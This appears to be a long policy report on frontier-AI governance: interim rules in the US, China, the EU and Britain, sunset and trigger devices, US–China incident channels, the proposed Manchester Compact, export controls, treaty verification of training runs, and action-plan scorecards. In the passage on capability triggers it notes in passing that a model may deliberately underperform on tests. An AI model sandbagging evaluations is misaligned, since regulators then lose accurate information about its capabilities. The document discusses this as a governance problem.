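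The reporting duty had no such protector, and it disappeared. If Commerce had finished its rule in 2024, the new administration would have had to withdraw it separately, but judging by what happened to the AI Diffusion rule, the duty might have lasted only a few months longer. Biden's officials would have protected it better by persuading Congress to attach it to a bill that had to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill.

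### China's Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. It issued the final version in July with six other agencies, and the rules took effect on 15 August. They are still in force more than three years later, with no end date.

The final version was much less strict than the draft. The draft would have required all generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee, while the final rules require only effective steps to improve accuracy. The agencies also dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan and relied on penalties in existing laws instead. They exempted models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. This made sense for rules about what the public reads, but it leaves internal use uncovered.

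The measures lasted partly because they didn't need replacing. Regulators could already make providers register public chatbots, and 302 services had been registered by the end of 2024. The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. Meanwhile, officials handled new problems with separate rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content.

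China's interim measures are the best evidence that interim rules can last without a statute of their own, but their durability depends on features of the Chinese system. The measures rest on existing laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy, and no rival party can win an election and repeal them. An American agency could adopt the same rules, but it could not ensure that they would survive a change of administration.

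### The EU Code of Practice as a bridge

The EU wrote its interim measure into the permanent law. Until a European standard exists, developers of general-purpose models can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code and finished it in July 2025, about two months late.

Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Meta, for example, refused to sign but still had to meet the Act's duties. By contrast, a company that refused to sign the White House accord would have no duty under it.

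For the most capable models, signatories must write a safety framework, send it unredacted to the AI Office within five business days of completing it, and submit a report on each model before release. They must reassess the framework at least once a year, or sooner if an incident or near miss casts doubt on it. Developers and officials will therefore have used these procedures for some time before anyone turns them into a standard.

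The Act also sets a timetable for the handover. New models had to comply from August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce the rules from August 2026. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. If there was no adequate code by August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself, so companies that disliked the drafts had little to gain by stalling.

However, the Act sets no date for the standard that is supposed to replace the code. The EU's other AI standards are late, and companies that are comfortable with the code have little reason to hurry this one, except that following an approved standard gives them a legal presumption of compliance, which the code doesn't. If that incentive is too weak, the code may become permanent. This would be a modest failure compared with the others here, since the duties would stay in force.

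### How Britain's testing bill lapsed

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised, according to LabourList, "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill the following year would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and the testing institute independent of ministers.

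The bill never appeared. Ministers delayed it in early 2025, reportedly to align with the Trump administration, and then talked of introducing a broader bill later. Britain has kept the approach of a 2023 Conservative white paper, which left AI to some 90 existing regulators, under three prime ministers. Gina Neff, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, called this approach a "wait-and-see stop-gap" in New Statesman's *Does the UK need an AI Act?* (2025).

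By March 2026 the government had changed both its timetable and its argument. In *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*, Hersey (2026) reported the AI minister's view that the institute needed no additional statutory powers because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. Ministers had by then gone 20 months without producing the bill they had promised, which weakens the claim that they could act quickly.

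Keir Starmer left office in July without introducing it. That month the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a regulator with the power to compel access to models, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress under Andy Burnham either. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

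The government is now open to compulsory testing but has no plan to introduce it. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider it if existing mechanisms failed to provide adequate safeguards, according to UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*. He did not say what would count as failure. In September the testing institute wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model, ANI's *Build machines that serve us* reported. The government treated this as a diplomatic problem and negotiated, though many people would count it as a failure of the existing mechanisms.

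The plan lapsed without any minister having to announce its end or any MP having to vote against it. If the promise had included a date, reporters could at least have asked on that day where the bill was. The October 2026 package has the same weakness. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that it contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

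### Devices for the handover

A sunset clause is supposed to force a legislature to decide, but the legislature can keep extending a temporary programme without making it permanent, or let it lapse despite broad support. Both happened to an American programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists. In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to write interim rules within six months and set the authority to expire after three years. It then kept extending the programme for more than a decade. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but one senator objected to a quick vote and the authority lapsed.

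A sunset works better if its expiry hurts the people who could block the replacement. The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress then did nothing, companies would face the state laws again, which would give their lobbyists a reason to want a permanent federal law. In the meantime, the states would be worse off. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Utah legislator Doug Fiefia telling a panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". At the 2026 rate, three years is nine doublings. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that in November Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revised bill under which stronger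 state laws would survive.

Review dates are less disruptive because the measure stays in force while officials examine it, but it is also harder to notice when they fail. California's technology department, for example, must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but legislators can ignore the recommendations. A stronger clause would put them into effect after, say, 90 days unless the legislature voted them down.

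Legislators can also wait until a practice has been shown to work before writing it into statute. California did this with the companies' safety frameworks, and the House draft would put existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that developing best practices with companies shows regulators what is feasible. Regulators might find, for example, that limits on intolerable risk are workable but that a required level of resistance to jailbreaks isn't.

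But companies shape the practice before legislators see it, so the law may only confirm what the companies were willing to do. Secrecy is another obstacle. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the June framework could become a foundation for fuller federal oversight, but that would be difficult while the framework is unpublished. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. Congress would have to see the framework and the results of its first reviews before it could judge whether to write the practice into law.

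Phased duties give companies time to prepare and regulators time to hire. But each later start date is another chance to lobby for a delay, as happened with the EU's high-risk rules. Drafters can reduce this risk by first starting the duties that need no further guidance, and by requiring a vote for any postponement.

A capability trigger applies a duty when models reach a measured level of skill, which avoids guessing at dates. The EU code has a version of this, under which signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that none of their models has reached, and estimate when their models will reach it. One weakness is the test, since a model may underperform on purpose or the developer may choose a lenient measure. Delay is just as serious, because task horizons double every four months at the 2026 rate. An institute that tests every six months could detect the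 trigger six months late, when horizons would be 2.8 times as long. If a legislature then needs a year to pass a law, the total delay is 18 months and horizons would be about 23 times as long. A trigger should therefore activate a duty that legislators have already passed, whereas Narayan's condition for compulsory testing would only start the discussion.

### Whether to wait or legislate early

Some advocates of regulation worry that interim measures remove the pressure for a law. The British case supports this concern, since ministers treated the institute's voluntary work as a reason not to give it powers. American companies can use the accord to make a similar argument. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord opened the door to future regulation but consists largely of voluntary measures.

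Yet interim measures have also made laws easier to write. Biden's order gave state legislators a threshold, and the companies' voluntary frameworks gave them a duty that the largest developers could hardly call impossible, since they had already volunteered for it. A private arrangement mostly helps ministers show that they have acted. Interim measures seem to help lawmaking more when outsiders can see them and their results, because legislators can then copy them and critics can identify their faults.

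The opposite worry is that an early law will lock in mistakes. If the EU had passed the AI Act as the Commission first proposed it, the law would have had no rules for general-purpose models. The US has a poor record of correcting such mistakes. A 1986 privacy law gives emails weaker protection once a provider has stored them for more than 180 days, a distinction that dates from when few people kept old messages online. Courts and company policies have largely worked around the distinction, but Congress has never removed it.

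This worry matters more where laws are harder to amend. The EU passed the Omnibus about eight months after the Commission proposed it, so its legislative mistakes are less permanent than critics suggest, although this first major correction was a delay. Amending federal law is harder in the US, so a US statute should contain fewer technical details and give the regulator more room to revise them.

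The British experience therefore strengthens the case for legislating early on access and incident reporting, where mistakes are easy to correct. For technical limits on models, it is better to start with an interim rule that has a firm end date.

American planners may have to rely on interim measures for some time. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. If Trump refuses to sign a frontier AI law, the present safeguards will have to last until at least January 2029. The June order has no end date or review date.

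## Coordinating with other countries

National safeguards apply only to developers the government has some power over, so Britain would need an agreement before it could send inspectors to a training run in Texas or Hangzhou. Such agreements range from shared scientific reports, which bind nobody, to treaties that let foreign inspectors into a country's data centres. Governments have mostly kept to the weaker kinds of agreement on frontier AI.

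| Form | How much it binds | Checking it needs | Working example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | Not at all | Ordinary scientific review | International AI Safety Report |
| Joint testing | Not at all, since institutes choose to take part | Testers repeat each other's work | The international network of institutes |
| Incident channel | A promise to call and to answer | Each side compares the call with its own records | The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 |
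| Common standards | Politically, until a law adopts them | Company reports, or audits | The G7 code of conduct for AI developers |
| Coordinated export controls | Through each country's own law | Customs and checks on buyers | American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines |
| Treaty with inspection | Under international law | Declarations and inspectors | The Chemical Weapons Convention, with nothing similar for AI |

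### Shared science and joint testing

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. In it, about a hundred experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. They give negotiators from different countries the same starting facts, but by design they recommend no policies. China, the EU and Britain backed the second edition, while the United States, which had supported the first, did not.

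In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created its own scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel's work overlaps with Bengio's report, but it gives small countries a say in who writes the assessment, which may make them more willing to accept the findings. The panel's mandate excludes military AI. The panel and Bengio's report both rely mainly on published evidence, so neither can provide much information about the models that companies use only internally.

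The institutes' network began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, but not China. In its first joint exercise, three institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in how they set up a test could change the score. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents. Consistent testing matters because a treaty that limited what a model may do would be unenforceable if two countries' testers got different results from the same model.

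The network deals only with methods. Members do not have to act on each other's findings, and membership does not give them access to unreleased models, as British testers found in September 2026. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called in November for more international cooperation on testing new models, Cyprus Mail reported. The network could organise such tests, but only the developers, or a government with power over them, can supply the models.

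### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. In the 1967 Arab–Israeli war they used it to explain what their fleets in the Mediterranean were doing. The hotline made each side less likely to mistake the other's precautions for an attack, though it did not limit any weapons.

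An AI agent could cause the same kind of mistake. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche asking how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, which is a practical question after the Medicare breach.

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to China's Commerce Ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to create a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold another dialogue by November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy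 (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The commitments appear only in each side's own statement, and the two statements use different names for the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as reported by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, while Beijing calls them the China-US AI Dialogue.

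The November exchange may have taken place, but there is no public confirmation that it did. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use it to share testing methods and set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網) then gave the date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. But in early December The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which drew on the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the direct line as unclear. Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

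Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of what they would be or when they would be set up (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

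The military understanding is the most specific of these promises and the least well documented. No written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In 2024 Biden and Xi made a narrower promise, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the two governments put it in writing. The new promise covers far more decisions, so definitions matter much more. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two sides still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

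The incident channel has the same gap, because nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident or who would receive a report. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese AI strategy institute, told a forum in Hong Kong that the two sides should align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report. A short first version could require each side to notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent under its jurisdiction had entered the other's computer systems without permission. The notice would give the time, the systems involved and a technical contact, without admitting fault.

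Even a hotline between governments depends on domestic rules, because a company is usually the first to learn of such a break-in, and no general federal law requires an American developer to tell its own government. If OpenAI took 83 days to email Australia, a hotline would have gone unused for most of that time. A government may also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A technical contact point with staff on duty and weekly tests would be harder to shut down for political reasons than a line between ministers.

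*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin column by Gilad Abiri, proposes a larger subject for the next round of US-China AI talks, which is what developers must do before they release a system. This is a sensible choice because both governments already test or register models at home, and they could discuss a checklist of pre-release requirements without revealing how any model works.

### China's own proposals

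China would rather coordinate mostly through the United Nations. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 the government published an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. The proposals cover both safety and developing countries' access to technology. In September 2026 the Foreign Ministry repeated that the UN should have the central role and offered to continue the talks with Washington (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)).

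This offer is attractive to countries that have neither frontier developers nor advanced chips, while the American plan mainly offers them a chance to buy American technology. The proposals are weak, however, in that they put few checkable duties on frontier developers, including Chinese ones. Beijing is also building bilateral ties. In November it agreed with Australia to hold a regular dialogue on AI safety, governance and use, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*.

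### The Manchester Compact

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has the most developed common standard for frontier developers, a code of conduct it adopted in October 2023. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to questions about how they follow the code. About twenty organisations answered in the first round. Readers can compare the answers, but nobody checks them. China is not a member of the G7.

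Andy Burnham's initiative of 30 November 2026 would include both China and outside checks. He wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, based on his four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and AI for the public good. The Prime Minister's Office says he is also opening the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. The institute is to publish its proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026, which would give officials almost a year to debate them before the Manchester summit. At home, the new Cabinet committee is to manage AI's risks and opportunities.

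Burnham sees the matter as urgent because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human involvement. The institute told him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but said it was "highly uncertain", IBTimes UK reported. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act, according to Head Topics.

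Some of the guardrails would be easier to enforce than others, because inspectors from different countries would be more likely to agree that a company had broken them. Inspectors would probably agree about a late incident report or a refusal to admit an independent examiner, but they might not agree about "AI is a force for good", which is an aim rather than a rule. Human control is a middle case. Inspectors could check that a developer has a way to shut down its agents, but nobody can yet show that it would work on a much more capable system.

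The G20 suits the purpose because it includes the United States, China and the EU, where nearly all frontier developers are based. But it has no inspectors and can't bind its members, and because it works by consensus, one reluctant president could reduce the compact to a general statement that safety is important.

Other governments' known positions mostly predate the proposal. The Associated Press contrasted Burnham's warning with Trump's claim in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. VOA reports that Trump also opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Yet he announced joint guardrails with Xi, which suggests that he objects more to other countries writing guardrails than to guardrails themselves. A US-China agreement later endorsed by the G20 may have a better chance than a British text.

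Xi's remark about human control is close to Burnham's core principle, but there is less sign of agreement on slowing development. At the Hong Kong forum Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Much of Burnham's concern is about such systems, so an agreement on them looks easier to negotiate than one on the general pace of AI.

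Stanciuc (2026) reported in September, in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. Britain has the testers for the role, but it is less obviously neutral because those testers depend on American goodwill for access to models. Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign the February 2025 Paris AI summit declaration, which China signed.

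### Export controls

Export controls are more binding than any of these arrangements because each country enforces them through its own law. The United States restricted the sale of chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands, where the other leading manufacturers are, adopted their own controls in 2023. Together, these controls make it very hard for Chinese factories to produce the best AI chips in quantity, and Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind". But the governments published no joint agreement, so each still decides for itself what to restrict.

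Chips are harder to control than the machines that make them, since a Chinese company can rent chips abroad without importing any. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented overseas data centres will provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If China lost both sources and nothing replaced them, it would have about 60% of the forecast total. A training run that would have taken six months using the full total would then take ten.

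On 16 November the Commerce Department tried to close the rental route with a rule that requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). The rule is more a control on third countries than an agreement with them. It is narrower than the abandoned Diffusion rule, which gave most of the world a quota.

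The main drawback of tightening export controls is that it makes Chinese inspectors less likely to trust a government's declarations and Chinese officials less likely to answer its calls. Washington announced the rule three days before Trump met Xi, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. China then extended a pause on its own export curbs for gallium and other minerals used in chips, but a Commerce Ministry researcher said it still had "many options". But controls also give a government something to trade. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and a future AI agreement could offer chips on similar terms.

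### Gladstone's fifth line and other plans for a treaty

In the fifth line of effort of the Gladstone plan, Harris and colleagues proposed an international agency to monitor whether countries complied with the safeguards once they were in international law. They separately proposed that the United States and its partners form an "AI Supply Chain Control Regime" to limit the spread of advanced chips and the equipment used to make them.

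The two halves need different partners. A supply-chain regime can work with only the few countries that make the chips and machines, but the agency needs China's consent. By late 2026 the supply-chain regime exists informally, in the controls just described, and the agency does not exist. This is roughly what one would expect, since governments find it easier to deny a rival something than to let its inspectors in.

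Other proposals divide the work among several bodies. Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four:

- a commission that establishes what scientists agree on
- an organisation that sets safety standards and might check compliance, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is one model
- a partnership that gives poorer countries access to advanced AI
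- a joint research project on safety

This separation is useful in practice because states can start the first before settling the second. The UN panel already resembles the commission, and the institutes' network does a little of the research. The standards body, the only one that would constrain anyone, has no counterpart yet.

A 2025 proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, goes much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, so the ban would cover training runs that many companies now do routinely. Groups of more than 16 leading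 chips would have to be in declared, monitored facilities. The researchers borrow from nuclear and chemical arms control, and acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

Existing treaties fall well short of this. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first binding treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it the same day. It requires states to assess AI's risks to rights and to provide remedies, but it exempts national security, leaves states some choice over how to cover private companies, and relies on states' own reports. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, and it still didn't have them at the end of 2025.

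The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows what inspection can achieve. In 2023 inspectors confirmed that countries had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, some 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors also routinely visit commercial chemical plants, which is a helpful precedent for AI, since private companies largely develop it. However, Syria hid part of its programme, and no member has ever used its right to demand a "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, probably because each fears being inspected in return.

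### What verification would require

Suppose that two rival states agree to limit the size of training runs. To trust each other they would need to go through something like these steps:

1. Each declares its advanced chips and where they are. Few factories make such chips, so inspectors can compare the declarations with production records.
2. Each looks for undeclared sites, using satellite images, electricity use, purchases of equipment and its spies.
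3. At declared sites, the developer saves snapshots of a model during training, with a log of the data and calculations in between.
4. Inspectors choose a few stretches at random and repeat them. If the results don't match the log, the developer has hidden something.
5. They do this on sealed computers that both sides trust and that can't send anything out, so that neither can steal the other's model.

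Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, worked out a version of steps three and four in 2023. Random checks are what make it affordable. If a secret run occupies a share f of the declared chips and inspectors examine s chips at random, the chance that they catch it is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^s

If the run uses 10% of the chips, inspectors have about a 96% chance of catching it with 30 checks. If it uses 1%, they need about 300 checks for a 95% chance. Both numbers are manageable even for a very large data centre, provided each check works.

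The formula doesn't cover undeclared chips. How hard those are to find depends on the limit the treaty sets. An early-2024 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the round figure used earlier, and draws about 1.4 kilowatts with cooling. At those rates, a secret run lasting a year would need the following.

| Limit, in FLOP | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Power |
|---|---|---|
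| 10^24 | About 80 | 0.1 megawatts |
| 10^26 | About 7,900 | 11 megawatts |
| 10^27 | About 79,000 | 110 megawatts |

A site that draws 110 megawatts is hard to hide from a satellite or a power company, while 80 chips fit in a small room. The proposal with the 10^24 limit therefore has to include monitoring of groups as small as 17 chips, since 16 would take about five years to reach the limit. A stricter limit protects against more models but requires far more intrusive inspection. Newer chips worsen this trade-off because fewer of them can do the same work.

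Some promises would be even harder to check. Anthropic's Dario Amodei now proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, as the Free Press Journal notes. To verify one, inspectors would have to find out how much of a laboratory's research its own AI systems do, which companies currently measure themselves, using their own methods. The military understanding would be hard to verify because a weapon that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that doesn't. The difference is in software that the weapon's owner can change overnight.

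Incident reports and outside testing are much easier to verify, so a first agreement could include them without requiring sealed computers or chip counts. If a company must have a model tested before sale, anyone can see whether the model is on sale, and the testers know whether they tested it.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The nuclear comparison works best for chips, which are physical, expensive and made in few places, like the equipment that enriches uranium. It works badly for model weights because, unlike highly enriched uranium, they can be copied, and a thief can do so in hours. A country that gives up its uranium no longer has it, but no inspector can prove that a government has kept no copy of a model's weights.

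Nuclear inspectors also have a stable quantity to look for. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and the physics doesn't change. A compute limit weakens as training methods improve. At the eight-month halving rate used earlier, it would be about three times too high a year after leaders signed. An AI treaty would need a technical body that could lower the limit without a new ratification, and states are reluctant to give anyone that power.

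Civilian and military uses are also easier to distinguish for nuclear technology than for AI. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, while weapons use about 90%, so a sample gives inspectors strong evidence of intent. The same AI chips can train models to design medicines or pathogens, and a single model may be able to do both.

One failure of nuclear inspection does hold a lesson for AI. During the 1980s Iraq passed the IAEA's inspections of its declared sites while it worked on a bomb at others. Inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement that lets them visit undeclared sites, though not every country has accepted it. An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness as the earlier nuclear inspections.

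### Domestic law first, or agreement first

Britain will seek common safeguards through the G20 before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The argument for this order is that a country that regulates alone loses business to countries that don't regulate, and the public gains little if the risky work moves there. Companies make the same point about themselves. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that slowing internal development had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage.

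The argument for starting at home is that other countries discount promises from a government that hasn't shown it can keep them. The United States banned most aerosols containing ozone-destroying chemicals in 1978, and by the time it negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, its industry had less to lose from a worldwide limit. In 1997, American diplomats agreed to cut greenhouse gas emissions under the Kyoto Protocol. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared developing countries similar duties, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Because the Senate feared that such a treaty would put the United States at a disadvantage, Kyoto also lends some support to the British argument.

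The two arguments apply to different duties. A law on incident reports and testing does not drive training runs abroad, so Britain could take one to Manchester as a working model. The law would also give Britain reports to send through an incident channel. But a country that limits the scale or speed of development on its own could lose its developers without much reducing global risk. A legislature could instead pass such a limit with a clause that brings it into force once named countries adopt an equivalent.

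The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and it is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. If an AI limit depends on other countries joining, the condition should therefore name only the two or three countries whose developers matter most.

Timing is another reason not to wait. If Britain starts a bill only after the Manchester summit and Parliament takes a year, the law would arrive around the end of 2028, and a general election is due by August 2029. An agreement could easily be delayed past both dates.

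Work on verification can begin before either the law or the agreement is in place. The nuclear test-ban treaty is not in force, but its network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. Governments could likewise pay now for sealed computers and methods of checking training logs. If Trump and Xi agree on joint guardrails, their officials will need a way to check that both sides are following them, and nobody can build one in the weeks between a summit and a signing.

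## Judging whether a plan is being carried out

Most of the evidence on whether a government is carrying out its own AI plan is public or ought to be, so checking it doesn't require sealed computers. It requires a consistent set of questions, because a plan with a hundred measures is likely to include a few successes that ministers can cite even if most of the plan has stalled.

### A seven-point test

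Officials are much more likely to carry out a measure if it has the seven things in the table.

| Point | Why it matters | A measure that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| A named lead body | Otherwise each agency can assume that another is doing the work. | America's AI Action Plan assigns nobody to prepare for a system that escapes its developers' control. |
| Legal authority | Without it, officials can only ask. | Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no right to test a model before release. |
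| A deadline | Ministers can postpone an undated measure for years without ever being late. | Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models but gave no date. |
| Money | An unfunded task has to compete with the agency's older duties for staff. | The White House has announced no budget for the Super Intelligence Force. |
| An observable result | Outsiders need something they can check. | Nobody has to publish the results of reviews under the June 2026 order. |
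| A consequence for failure | People put off work that they can skip at no cost. | A company that breaks the September accord faces no penalty under it. |
| A date for review | Thresholds and tests go out of date. | The June order has no review date. |

The observable result is the easiest point to misjudge because it can be confused with an output. An output is something officials produce, such as a guideline or a task force, while a result is a change in what someone does. If a testing centre publishes an evaluation and a department then refuses to buy the model, the evaluation is an output and the refusal is a result.

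The US government could state publicly what its framework for testing AI models covers while keeping its methods of assessment classified, so secrecy is not a strong reason to withhold this information. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have treated encryption this way for decades, stating publicly which key lengths they cover.

When officials miss a deadline, the consequence can be something other than a fine, such as a default rule that then takes effect or a hearing at which a minister has to explain the delay.

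### America's AI Action Plan after one year

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a research institution that Congress founded, is the most thorough count of what the US government has done. It looks for public evidence of progress on each of the plan's 103 recommendations up to 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 | 7% |
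| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The Wilson Center concludes that there has been progress on most of the recommendations, which is true if partial implementation counts. But even the seven completed items are outputs in the sense above. For the last row, agencies may have done some work in secret, but voters can't tell whether they did.

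The review doesn't count safety and security items separately, so readers have to find them in the text. Model testing has progressed the most. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It has also published a preliminary assessment, made with AISI, of the hacking ability of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. The public record doesn't show whether any agency has used the findings to decide what to buy or how to protect infrastructure.

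The standards agency NIST has issued a first draft on secure data centres that analyses threats and gives basic recommendations. In two memoranda, NSPM-11 and NSPM-12, the president told agencies to get faster access to advanced models, plan high-security computing and improve cloud security. These are instructions to start work, and the review doesn't report the results.

Biosecurity has the weakest record. The plan called for stronger enforcement of the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. A 2024 framework still applies, but the Wilson Center found no government-wide replacement with that enforcement. It also found no official channel for suppliers to warn each other about suspicious customers. Agencies could have met part of this task by publishing a document, which the Wilson Center found was the easiest kind of task for departments to complete, so failing here is worse than failing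 to build a power station in a year.

The Wilson Center isn't fully independent of the government, because the president appoints most of its trustees. Its review is also sympathetic, attributing slow construction to how hard it has become to build in America. Both facts make its low count of completed items more believable, since a friendly reviewer had little reason to understate the count.

### Britain's report on itself

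In January 2026, the UK government published its own count of progress after one year. *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reports that ministers had met their commitments on 38 of 50 actions, or 76%. The prime minister's data science team built an online dashboard that shows the status of each action, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

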